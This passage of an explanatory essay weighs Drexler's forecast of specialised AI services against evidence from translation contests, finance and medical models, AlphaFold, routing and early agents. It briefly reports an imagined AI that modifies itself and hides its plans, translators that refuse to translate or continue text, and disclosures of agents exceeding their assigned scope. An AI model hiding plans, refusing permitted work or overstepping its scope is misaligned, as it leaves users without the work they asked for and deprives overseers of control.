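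Some parts of the model could be removed with almost no loss in translation quality. A team from the Athena Research Center in Greece took out the part that processes images, dropped about a quarter of the vocabulary, and stored most of the remaining numbers less precisely. This shrank the model to 6.6 gigabytes and lowered its Czech-to-German score on an automatic scale from 56.3 to 56.1. But when the Spanish research centre Vicomtech removed half of the units in the network's intermediate layers, the score fell to 26, and further training on translations raised it only to 44.

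As Drexler expected, developers do remove parts that a translator never uses to make it more efficient, provided that those parts are separate. The units inside the network are much harder to sort into those that translate and those that do something else. Race cars and buses are poor analogies for such a system because the same parts serve many purposes.

The competition also let teams choose their own starting model. The Latvian company Tilde trained a model specially for Czech and German and scored 59.3. Another entrant used a compressed copy of Gemma 4, the next version of Google's general model, without any training for translation, and scored 58.7. Waiting for a newer general model brought nearly the same gain as specialising, though the scores were computed automatically and the small difference may not mean much.

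### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that got about half of its training text from financial documents. It beat general models of the previous year, such as OPT with 66 billion parameters, on most financial tasks. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), BloombergGPT far outperformed them at judging sentiment, though BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, did better at picking out names.

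BloombergGPT, a model trained on financial documents, had lost most of its advantage over general models before anyone outside Bloomberg could use it. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before BloombergGPT was announced. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared general models with finance-specific ones. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right without examples in the prompt, against 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was also well ahead at classifying sentiment, but BloombergGPT kept a small lead at identifying names.

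BloombergGPT's lead over OPT suggests that financial data still helps when models are of similar size. GPT-4 was almost certainly trained with far more computation, so the comparison with it mainly shows that a company with a specialist's budget could not keep up with a developer that spread its costs across industries, as Barnett's arithmetic predicts. Older, smaller specialised models also did well. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a model from 2018, scored about 95 at sorting headlines about the price of gold, compared with 86 for GPT-4. BERT was also cheaper for this fixed task, which had thousands of labelled examples.

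Medicine gave a closer contest. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 further on medical questions, and it scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In November 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported 90.2% with GPT-4 and a method they called Medprompt, which left the model's weights alone:

1. For each exam question, the software finds similar questions in a set that comes with answers.
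2. It puts these into the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote for them.
3. It asks the exam question several times with the answer options in a different order, then takes the most common answer.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had scored about 82%, below Med-PaLM 2, so its lead with Medprompt came entirely from the prompting method. Medprompt was arguably a kind of specialisation, because it relied on thousands of solved medical questions. Med-PaLM 2 was also adapted from a general model, but it had the medical material in its weights rather than its prompt.

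Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so it had an interest in the result. The trend continued in 2024, when the Microsoft team reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96% on the same questions without special prompting. Exam questions test only a small part of medicine, and these scores don't show which system a hospital should trust with patients.

### Where separate systems kept their lead

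The strongest case for specialisation comes from outside language. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. At a 2020 contest its typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind trained it on known protein structures, with a network designed around the geometry of the problem. No chatbot of 2023 could do anything comparable. In 2023, GraphCast forecast the weather more accurately than the leading European physical model on 90% of the measures DeepMind tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

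These systems look just like the services Drexler described. Each takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output, and neither could translate a sentence. Both use data that are plentiful but hardly appear in ordinary text, so training on such text gives a language model no advantage.

Some specialised systems have also survived within language. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the 2026 translation conference, lists an entry for Northern Sami that uses dictionaries and hand-written rules, a method older than neural translation. Large companies have instead started from general models. According to its title, a paper from the Russian company Yandex adapts a 235-billion-parameter model to translation and then uses it to train one with 8 billion. Barnett predicted this sequence, from a general model to a small specialised one.

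Another way to save money is to send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent each request to a cheap model first, used a small scoring model to estimate whether the answer was reliable, and used a more expensive model only if it was not. If the cheap model costs $1 per thousand requests, the expensive one costs $30, and the scorer accepts 80% of the cheap answers, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 30 = $7 per thousand instead of $30. Chen and colleagues reported matching GPT-4's accuracy on some tasks at up to 98% lower cost.

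Drexler pictured specialised services as tiles on which requests would fall, with slower services to catch those that fell in the gaps. ChatGPT used a similar arrangement when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with a router that chose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Drexler's 2023 forecast that general language services would use several models was right about the most popular one. But his tiles were subjects, with one service for chemistry and another for law, whereas OpenAI's router mainly sorted requests by difficulty, and both models covered every subject.

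Some translation teams choose models by subject, or at least by language. One WMT entry in 2026 used a different model for each language pair. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, divided the work by role instead. One language model writes a translation and repeatedly improves it, producing a pool of candidates. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. Drexler had described systems that propose and systems that criticise, but he had not expected general models with different prompts to do both jobs.

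### Whether GPT-4 was a bounded service

A system can be general and still do only what someone asks, so these comparisons don't settle whether Drexler was right to expect services instead of agents. He argued this point with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, in the discussion of Barnett's review.

Barnett had credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Kokotajlo replied that the world already looked more unified than a reader of Drexler's 2019 report would have expected. He argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same weights, and therefore the same memories and nearly the same values, with no factions among them. Nobody had doubted that AI systems could be copied, he said, but Drexler had depicted a modular economy of many different components, and instead there were three big laboratories with three big models. Kokotajlo thought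 OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, and that agents would come next.

Barnett answered that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals. He said it replied to a user's request and then stopped, which was the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. Barnett conceded that the model was highly general and not very modular. But he pointed out that its values partly depended on the prompt, and that companies might still divide the work as they do among human assistants, who are also general.

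Much of this dispute was about the word "unified". Kokotajlo meant that the copies resemble each other, and Barnett meant that they act together. Each described 2023 accurately under his own definition. A thousand identical calculators are unified in Kokotajlo's sense, but they are not an agent. The similarity would matter if the copies started to pursue a goal, because they would have less to disagree about than different systems would. GPT-4 provided no test of this in 2023.

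Kokotajlo also thought that Yudkowsky's informal 2017 scenario, in which a company's AI modifies parts of itself and learns to hide its plans, was more prophetic than Drexler's report. Barnett credited Yudkowsky with expecting networks that nobody can interpret, but saw no resemblance between the rest of the scenario and how models were trained in 2023. Barnett was right, judging by the evidence from that year.

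People were already trying to turn GPT-4 into an agent. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that gives the model a goal, asks it for the next step, carries out that step with tools such as web search, and feeds back the result, repeating until the goal is reached. It became very popular within weeks, but it seldom finished difficult tasks and often repeated the same steps. On WebArena, a 2023 test of everyday tasks on copies of real websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

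The failures fit janus's argument about long chains of steps, since an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task only about 12% of the time. Auto-GPT ran a model in a loop, and later training made models reliable enough for this to work. In January 2025 OpenAI released an agent that uses a web browser, and coding agents that edit files and run tests became ordinary tools for programmers that year.

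Kokotajlo had expected developers to put larger models into setups like Auto-GPT's and to add learning on the job. They did build such setups with larger models, but the agents on sale in 2025 mostly worked with fixed weights and kept notes in files. The separation between learning and performing that Drexler emphasised therefore still held, though these agents did more than a translation program that returns text.

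By 2026, agents had spread to translation. Five of the 26 papers that Machine Translate lists for WMT's general translation task call their systems agents in their titles. These systems plan, check and revise as agents do, but their goal is still only to translate a text.

Giving a model a narrow job also doesn't guarantee that it will behave narrowly. *Hy-MT3* reports as progress that the new model has largely stopped completing or extending the text it was supposed to translate, as its predecessor sometimes did. The WMT programme includes tests for translators that refuse to translate. A translator built from a general model sometimes continues a story instead of translating it, although Drexler had written that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". The same problem can do more damage with agents, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had exceeded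 the scope people had assigned them.

### Verdicts on architecture, deployment and agency

The forecast that developers would reach broad abilities by combining specialised systems had proved wrong for language by the end of 2023. GPT-4 got most of its breadth from a single pretraining run, and Drexler accepted this. Outside language, the forecast of separate systems held up, since AlphaFold and GraphCast had no serious general rivals. Routing queries between models has become more common since then, but this does little to support the original forecast because the models are mostly general.

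Drexler's forecast about deployment was partly right. In 2023 people mostly used language models through bounded services, as he expected, but the same few models ran many of those services. His claim that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path depends on the word "efficient". The translation system that WMT's judges ranked best in 2025 could certainly plan a route. A small one like Tencent's probably does it badly, and its developers have little reason to improve it. Evidence since 2023 has made this part of his forecast look somewhat better, because smaller models fitted to a task do seem to have an advantage when the volume is high.

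At the end of 2023, the leading language models were accurately described as services that answer requests, and attempts to turn them into agents had mostly failed. Drexler had also claimed that agents would add little value once comprehensive services existed. This still can't be tested, because services do not yet cover everything. But companies built agents without waiting for comprehensive services, and large numbers of programmers have paid for them. In 2023 Drexler wrote that language models might make general agents more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he saw less need for them.
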